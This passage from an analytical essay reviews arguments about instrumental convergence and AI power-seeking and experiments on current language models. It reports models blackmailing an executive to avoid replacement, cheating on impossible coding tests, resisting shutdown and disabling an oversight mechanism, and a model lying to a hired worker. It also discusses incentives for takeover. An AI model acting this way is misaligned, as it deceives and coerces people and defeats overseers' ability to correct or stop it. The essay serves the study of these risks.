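But perfectly human motives wouldn't solve the second problem. Carlsmith says that, by the logic of the classic argument, even an AI with ideal human values and conscience would take over the world, though by honourable means. So human-likeness makes an AI easier to predict, but getting it to accept correction requires something else.

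Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no real chance to go rogue, then keep training and testing it at its new level before giving it more freedom. This would require patience from companies that are racing each other. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still check and restrain, and which might help solve the problem for their successors. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep a smarter-than-human AI obedient, and he wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone has to try it.

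### Desperation and calm

If the imitation view is right, models may also have picked up the human traits that make people dangerous. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* by looking for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". Then they recorded the network's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They could add the resulting pattern for each emotion to the network's activity, or subtract it, while the model did something else.

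One task tested whether the model would resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Without intervention, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a little desperation raised the rate to 72%, and adding a little calm lowered it to zero. The researchers had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognized tests too well and never blackmailed anyone.

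They found a similar effect on cheating. In seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed desperation and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. In one task, the model had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. With added desperation, it wrote code that checked ten numbers and used a formula to guess the total, though nothing in its written reasoning sounded desperate.

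Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything. They think the network learned these patterns to predict how people in stories behave, and reuses them when it writes the Assistant's part. The same patterns also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. They matter for safety because they change what the model does. They seem to be an emotional counterpart to Häggström's z-desires, which function as desires without any feeling.

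Removing everything that resembles an emotion from a model may not make it safer. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced nervousness, the model blackmailed more often and justified it calmly, with few moral reservations. A small increase in anger also made blackmail more common. A large increase made it less common, because the model, acting as Alex, told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with.

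Lacking human-like traits is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A calmer Claude blackmailed nobody, although it still had states modelled on human emotions. Bostrom's paperclip machine kills everyone despite having no such states. That machine is imaginary, but the experiment with nervousness shows on a small scale how removing a human-like trait can also remove a restraint.

Marks and colleagues expect the dangers of persona-based systems to look familiar, and name ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. Learning from human text is a possible reason to expect AIs to resent working without pay, though Yudkowsky and Soares saw none. A network that portrays the Assistant as someone forced into menial work may also portray it as wanting revenge, and sabotage its developer in that role. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend treating the Assistant as though it had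 moral status, whether or not it does. Training it to deny having moral status could backfire if the network treats the denial as a lie. One advantage they see in familiar vices is that auditors know what to look for.

A well-adjusted AI might still come into conflict with us. Salib and Goldstein observe that humans fight wars even though they have similar minds and are fairly well aligned with one another. People and AIs would compete for scarce resources, and each side's choice between trade and violence would depend on what it expected the other to do. They propose giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that cooperation benefits both sides. This arrangement seems sensible between rough equals, but a system far more powerful than us might gain little from keeping to it.

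### Can developers choose the character?

People can be kind as well as vengeful, so the hope is to build an AI that resembles the better ones. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers this for a future AI modelled on the brain. If humans can bring about a good future, then a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well, but it would need good social motives, and nobody knows what code would produce them. Developers of language models try to teach motives, largely through more text, rather than write them in code.

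In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests like Alex's. They concluded that safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, hadn't prepared the models to act on their own. In dramatic situations, the models fell back on what they had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

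The obvious remedy was to train Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
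| Similar examples, with ethical reasons given | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The good examples alone helped surprisingly little, but examples that explained why the AI resisted helped much more. The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about temptations, even though the user always had the dilemma and the AI only talked. It also gave the best overall result in a broader check for misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on close imitations of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations less similar to the test.

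Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how a model predicts AIs will behave. They trained it on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. Some of the stories described their characters' inner lives, including healthy boundaries and calm under pressure. The training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The model's human-like mechanisms were useful here because they let developers influence its behaviour with the kind of material that influences people.

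OpenAI has had weaker results with a similar method. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which extra training documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse and documents about well-behaved ones made it behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports using Tice's documents on another model. The documents about badly behaved AIs made that model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the model had been trained on documents about good AIs or bad ones.

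Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, so the two results seem to conflict. But they tested this on training tasks meant to make the model harmless, which would tend to reinforce a good character. Training in reasoning mostly rewards right answers, so it is a harder test of whether a character lasts. The documents and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

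By December 2026 the view inside Anthropic was more guarded. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI models had used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such an incident, investigators have to work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They may no longer be able to learn this from its written reasoning, so Lindsey's team is putting more of its effort into reading the network's internal activity directly.

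## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

People who seize power usually want status, safety, revenge or the pleasure of being obeyed. A language model may pick up similar motives from human writing, but the argument that optimisation is enough to make AI dangerous can't depend on them. It relies instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power. Even a machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay would supposedly want to stay switched on, gather resources and keep people from interfering, because all of these would help it count. If this idea is wrong, a machine could have enormous ability and a very strange goal and still leave us alone.

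### The usual list

Steve Omohundro gave the first well-known list of such means in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected advanced AI systems to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent this. Bostrom's 2012 list is much the same, except that it splits self-improvement into better thinking and better technology.

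In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to keep itself running. A machine that lets someone replace its goal will stop working towards the present one, so it also has a reason to protect that goal, which is called goal integrity. A machine that thinks better can find better plans, better technology makes more plans possible, and nearly every plan uses matter, energy or money. Later writers grouped all of these together as power, which Carlsmith considers useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

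*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions an extreme case imagined by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet, people included, into computing equipment. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis without taking over anything, and the volunteers who maintain Lean certified the proof in November 2026. This shows that even a famously hard goal may not need such drastic means, but it doesn't refute Minsky, whose machine had no other goal.

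### Useful, but worth the trouble?

Bostrom argues that certain means would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed, and infers that many intelligent agents will pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds it plausible that some of these means are that widely useful, but rejects the inference. Gallow might well benefit from being a billionaire but has no plans to become one, because trying would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to upgrade its own mind first, because that would delay the milk. Melanie Mitchell makes the same point with the example of people sent to fetch a coffee.

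These errands are short, though, and nobody is trying to stop them. Someone who had to fetch coffee every morning for ten years might well buy a coffee machine, and someone whose rivals kept stealing the coffee might buy a lock. Companies want agents for long projects, where preparation has more time to be useful.

Some people have told Gallow that getting power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow replies that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about the machine's desires. That seems right about drawbacks like an hour's delay, which matters only if the machine minds waiting, but the machine's chance of failing depends on what it can do. A system that could take over a data centre unnoticed has one less reason to hold back than a system that would be caught.

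Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a tendency to pursue power wouldn't be enough for catastrophe. Thorstad likes to be paid every month, but wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because they find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail. The loss-of-control claim therefore needs the much stronger premise that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power to the point where succeeding would permanently disempower humanity.

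Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it takes for a means to "promote" a goal. Another philosophical paper, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that neither of two existing accounts supports a dangerous form of convergence. One defines promotion in terms of probability, and the other in terms of how well an action fits the goal.

### A theorem about keeping options open

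Turner and colleagues try to prove a claim about goals in general instead of relying on examples. They model the world as a finite set of *states*. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They ask what optimal policies tend to do when the reward function could be almost anything.

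Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the left door it shuts down permanently. Behind the right door it can settle permanently in any of three states, A, B or C. It cares about its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. Since we don't know its goal, we draw a value for each of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties have zero probability and no state is favoured, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The agent goes left only if shutdown is the best, so it goes right with probability 3/4. If there were 99 states behind the right door, the probability would be 99/100.

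The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose the four states have the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns any reward function that makes shutdown best into one that makes A best, so the functions that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. B and C are each best in another six of the 24 orders. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, among all the ways of assigning any given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the action as favour the alternative.

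"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the *power* of a state as the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onward, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can expect 1/2, because it gets whatever reward its goal assigns to shutdown. An agent that can choose the best of three states can expect 3/4. In this sense, an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power.

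The result also applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

An optimal agent doesn't necessarily seek power in this sense. For example, a crossroads might lead to three final states, two of which the agent could also reach by a more direct road. The crossroads gives the agent more power, but if each state is equally likely to be the best, the agent goes there only one time in three, because the crossroads is a detour on the way to the other two.

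The theorem rests on demanding assumptions. The agent must act optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated worlds, and it must know which state it is in. The states reachable by keeping options open must include a matching copy of those reachable by closing them off. The theorem also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, but developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

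They also note that assuming optimal behaviour can overstate power. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. For agents with limited knowledge, they suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning, without moving to a better position.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

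Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad objects that their proof leaves out the most important part. People usually cite shutdown avoidance to explain why we couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower us, so it doesn't explain why the machine would try. An agent devoted to saving whales would also do better with more options.

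Because people control the off switch, a machine that required near-certainty of staying on might have to control people. If good odds were enough, it could instead hide a copy of itself or be useful enough that nobody wanted to turn it off.

Thorstad also argues that the counting argument can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states where the agent could settle and the right door still leads to three, the best of the twelve lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12. The reasoning that predicted the agent would avoid shutdown now predicts that it will enter Dreamland and stay there.

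A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that all nine states are much like being shut down. Thorstad agrees, but says that we then can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state. The problem comes from valuing each state independently of the others. A paperclip machine would give all nine dream states the same low value, because no paperclips get made in any of them, and it would avoid ordinary shutdown for the same reason. We would therefore expect it to resist shutdown because it has a goal in the outside world, and counting states is a poor substitute for knowing that it has one.

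Thorstad's last objection is that the theorem counts shuffled versions of a reward function without showing that a system is likely to end up with one. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped. But a decent person's values aren't merely a matter of luck, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make that person any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a system that learned its values in reasonably good training may never have been at much risk of learning a shuffled version of them. This is a good objection to treating the proportion of bad reward functions as the probability of a bad machine, though how reassuring it is depends on how reliably training instils values.

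Thorstad is more optimistic than the evidence warrants. Some misalignment is almost certain, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. Thorstad finds nothing close to this in the known cases of misalignment, such as a simple agent trained to open chests with keys that learned to hoard the keys. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

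That answer shows that the model can describe what people think of such a plan, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky would expect of any capable system. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do. The early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail, even though it could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

### What an agent with random desires would do

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. The 3/4 in the example of the two doors is consistent with this because it comes from the further choice behind the right door.

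Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble over many outcomes averages the good with the bad, so its value tends to be middling. A sure outcome can be extremely good or extremely bad, so it is more likely to be the best option available. In one example with three acts, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable act and about a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. She is also more likely than not to preserve her desires in many simple decisions.

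The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's, which will be different. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can instead choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. All else being equal, random desires make her more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of her possible plans begin with playing.

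The biases are also modest. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say either. It is also unclear whether the biases make Sia more or less likely to kill people. Humans might threaten Sia's future choices, but other agents also create choices, so Sia might have fewer in a world without humans. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

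The roulette example depends on assuming very little about Sia's goals. Sia might want anything, including to pull the trigger exactly three times, and Gallow counts every such desire, so we can predict little about what Sia will do. A machine built to run a company would have goals that depend on staying in business, so it wouldn't choose roulette for the variety. But if we rely on knowing that much about a system's goals, we are no longer predicting its behaviour from intelligence alone.

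### Which kinds of power almost everyone would want

The most careful defence of the thesis is modest. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for what he calls a grain of truth in it. He describes an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events leading to various outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

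Tarsney then considers a "random agent", which maximises the expected value of a utility function we know almost nothing about. Every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values, we can't rule out any range of goals in advance, and the agent values some outcomes more than others.

Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes. In a weak position, each has a 1/3 chance whatever the agent does. In a strong position, the agent can shift up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another does better in the strong position, so a random agent chooses it with probability 1. Money, energy and computing power may give an agent roughly this kind of all-purpose advantage, though Tarsney admits this is an idealisation.

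Such an agent will also take risks to gain the advantage. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, its expected value is 0.333 in the weak position and 0.433 in the strong one. It would therefore accept up to a 23% risk of ending up with nothing for the chance to move to the strong position.

Tarsney gets a weaker result if the stronger position only adds some lotteries to those the agent already has. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position. It might not, because it may have no use for the extra lotteries. Survival usually fits this case. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it survived it could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

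Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney also compares positions that give control over different outcomes. A random agent is still more likely to choose one position over another if, after swapping the outcomes around, its range of lotteries would extend beyond the other's in every direction. But he proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

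The proof uses two kinds of control that suit different agents. With four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6. The table shows what each agent can expect from each position.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
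|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one wants to avoid that outcome, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome wants to make it more likely. We can't say which position an agent will regard as more powerful unless we know which kind of agent it is.

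### When absolute power is within reach

These complications matter less for an agent that could get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could prevent what it dislikes and secure what it likes, so no other position would be better for it, whatever its goals. Nobody could have quite that much power, but Tarsney shows that coming very close would be almost as attractive. But he thinks the thesis may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals face rivals, and where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life.

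Near-absolute power means control over nearly every outcome. A chess engine can't have that however well it plays, but a system that could do research, run factories, break into computers and outmanoeuvre governments might have a real chance of it. Wider and stronger abilities therefore make a takeover easier, and also make it more likely that systems with very different goals would have a reason to attempt one.

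Whether a system has reason to seize power still depends on what it could get by cooperating with people. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system and a failed one is worth 0. If cooperation would get it 0.9, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperation would get it 0.01, any chance above 1% is enough. Bostrom's paperclip machine has little to gain from cooperation, because people will never let it have more than a tiny fraction of the paperclips it could make. An agent with modest goals could get most of what it wants by cooperating. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts could reduce the incentive for takeover by making cooperation more valuable to more systems, but it would do little for a system that people could never come close to satisfying.

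AI systems in late 2026 are far from absolute power. They depend on people to run the power stations, and they share the world with rival systems and people who might oppose them. On Tarsney's account, instrumental convergence is little help in predicting how such systems will behave. For the same reason, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what a later system would do if it had a real chance of gaining absolute power.

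### Agents that don't maximise anything

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all study agents that pursue one consistent set of preferences as well as possible. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that a system can be goal-directed in a much looser way. People and organisations mostly pursue their goals unevenly, and they get a great deal done without pursuing any one goal as far as possible. Companies have good reason to want agents that finish their work, but those agents don't need to be willing to take over the world to finish it slightly better.

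One reply is that training would make an agent's preferences consistent. An agent that prefers Lisbon to Madrid, Madrid to Rome and Rome to Lisbon might pay a small fee for each exchange and end up where it started, with less money. Yudkowsky has argued that optimisation would remove such weaknesses and leave something that behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. Tarsney, who assumes that kind of agent in his own proofs, is sceptical. Training removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the system's reward, and many may never come up during training.

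In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, Francis Heylighen argues that a single-minded optimiser couldn't be very intelligent. Evolution gave animals many partial values, such as hunger, fear and curiosity, which take priority in different circumstances and limit each other. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once the hunger fades. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because it lets a creature adapt to situations nobody could have predicted. Language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from the many people who wrote their training text.

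Heylighen also argues that a pure maximiser could never work out how to seize power. Even a game of chess allows about 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves. A paperclip machine that tried to remove every possible obstacle would have to account for termites, rust, burrowing rodents and sunspots as well as every human being. It would also have to account for how its solutions interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites increases the risk of rust.

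This rules out a perfect optimiser, but a dangerous system wouldn't have to be perfect. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10^88 sequences, and generals have conquered countries without knowing everything in them. The point about competing values is more convincing, because a system that cares about several things has reasons not to sacrifice all of them for one. But competing values don't guarantee restraint, since Roman emperors had the full human mixture of values and still poisoned their rivals. Heylighen attributes that to an instinct for dominance that AI never evolved, but an emperor could also have had a practical reason, since a living rival might have him killed.

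### The version that survives

Most of the critics can accept that more power would help with a wide range of goals, but nobody has shown from first principles that almost any intelligent agent would disempower humanity if it could. The most defensible claim is somewhere between these two. A system probably has a reason to take control if it pursues goals in the wider world persistently over long periods, nothing else it values would hold it back, and it can expect to gain far more by taking control than by working with people, even allowing for the risk of failure. It matters little whether its goal is paperclips, proofs or profit, and it doesn't need human-like ambition. But this conclusion depends heavily on the conditions, and whether a real system meets them depends on how people build it and what situation they put it in.

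Even then, one agent can have power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as people presumably wouldn't if a machine tried to take their electricity supply.

A system might also dislike seeking power in itself, whatever the power would achieve. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect this aversion than to expect a love of power, so neither possibility changes the overall tendency. But developers can try to train the aversion into a system. Carlsmith tries to describe the result as a corrigible AI, which accepts correction even when resisting would serve its goals. The training would have to be very reliable, since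 Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

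## What experiments on current systems show

Whether a system has a reason to seize power depends largely on its goals and how stable they are, so researchers have begun testing whether today's language models have stable goals. In judging the results, it helps to ask whether the model pursued something nobody had asked it to pursue, and whether its behaviour needs a human-like explanation, such as fear or ambition. The strongest support for the argument that optimisation is enough to make AI dangerous would come from a model that pursued a goal of its own for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

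### Preferences that become more consistent

An agent with circular preferences, like the one that could pay to swap cities and end up where it started, isn't working toward any particular outcome. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such cycles in language models' preferences. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one wouldn't be mistaken for a preference.

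Next they tried to sum up each model's answers in a single ranking. Every outcome gets an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the score wobbles from one answer to the next. The scores then predict each choice:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the scores also predict choices the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's answers roughly follow a single ranking.

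The predictions improved steadily as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if answers were chosen by coin flip. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They also increasingly valued a situation by what it was likely to lead to, which is a simple form of treating it as a means.

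The rankings included preferences that probably no developer wanted. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which resembles goal integrity. More reassuringly, they tended to be more averse to gaining power by force. As models improved, those from different companies ranked outcomes more similarly, possibly because they had learned from much the same text. This similarity fits Salib and Goldstein's expectation that AIs will have roughly human goals.

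Ranking outcomes consistently doesn't show that a model would act to bring them about, though. Mazeika and colleagues made the models choose, and the choices had no consequences for the models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave their top-ranked answer a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance, but the ranking still failed to predict many answers, and naming a painting doesn't show that a model would work around someone guarding it. The researchers say the results don't show that current models resist changes to their values. The results also don't require a human-like explanation, since a system can rank outcomes consistently without caring about any of them.

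### Errors that become less consistent

A system could rank outcomes perfectly and still be too erratic to bring any of them about. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Three imaginary machines, each meant to pour 500 ml into a bottle, illustrate this measure.

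| What the machine pours | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 503 ml every time | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 ml and 504 ml alternately | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 497 ml and 503 ml alternately | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If a machine is meant to pour 500 ml, one that always pours 503 ml behaves as though it had the wrong target, while one that alternates between 497 and 503 ml pours the right amount on average but never exactly.

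Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and safety, and repairing real software. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

In every setting, errors were most incoherent on the questions where models reasoned longest or took the most actions. Those questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers were about as accurate as the shorter half, but the errors among the longer ones were much less consistent.

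As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. Apparently, they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

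Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But averaging several answers can reduce incoherence. When they did this with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. If bias² and variance both start at 1, for example, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.25 and incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts because it can't undo the first one, though it may have other ways of correcting itself.

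The two studies' results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and combined many of them into an average ranking, which smooths out the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model might have clear preferences and still act inconsistently over a long task, as people often do.

Error-incoherence also measures only the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so a model that fails once in a thousand attempts, each time in a different way, counts as very incoherent even though it is very reliable. The models in the study date from 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins have since shown that models don't always fail at long tasks. The researchers also chose tasks where the training objective roughly matched what people wanted. They worry that where it doesn't match, consistent error will dominate as models improve.

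### Blackmail and shutdown

Some experiments test what a model does when somebody is about to stop it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models from several companies in the blackmail scenario with Alex, the AI that handles a company's email. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails then showed that the company was turning away from that goal and replacing Alex. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80%.

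The instructions gave Alex a goal that blackmail would serve, though they didn't tell it to blackmail anyone. In another version, the company's plans no longer conflicted with Alex's goal, and the only threat was replacement. Models still blackmailed the executive at substantial rates, though generally less often than when the goals conflicted. They seemed to be protecting themselves without being told to.

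Kutasov and colleagues traced such behaviour in Claude largely to fiction about AIs. If they are right, the explanation is partly human-like, and the behaviour is not necessarily instrumental convergence, since the model may not have worked out that survival is useful for almost any goal.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether models would resist being shut down. Models worked through a series of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions anyway, and some did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that a user prompt telling models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.

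The results for GPT-5 and o3 suggest that those models had been balancing two instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and stopped once it was clear which mattered more. A machine like Bostrom's would carry on despite understanding the clearer instruction. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it kept going in most runs after a clear request, even though finishing a few maths problems seems too unimportant to justify disobeying. Still, a strong habit of completing tasks would explain this without any fear of death.

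*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people often conflate: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will probably do so, and that some will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's tests directly support only the first. The results for most of the other models Palisade tested could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

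### The dispute over role-play and prompting

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think much of this work repeats the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*). A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and caused great excitement when she first saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, did with his trainers. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

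The parallel with AI is closest where the experimenter supplies the behaviour. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects because researchers had instructed them to, which showed mainly that the models follow instructions.

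Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, ran a test in which it told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and that "Nothing else matters". The models then found that their developers had a different goal, and some disabled an oversight mechanism. Quanta Magazine objected that the models had been instructed to show the single-mindedness that people found alarming. Summerfield and colleagues say that a menacing story can also make an ordinary result look dangerous. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better, and nobody would call that an existential risk. A model that wavers between finishing its problems and shutting down may be doing much the same thing.

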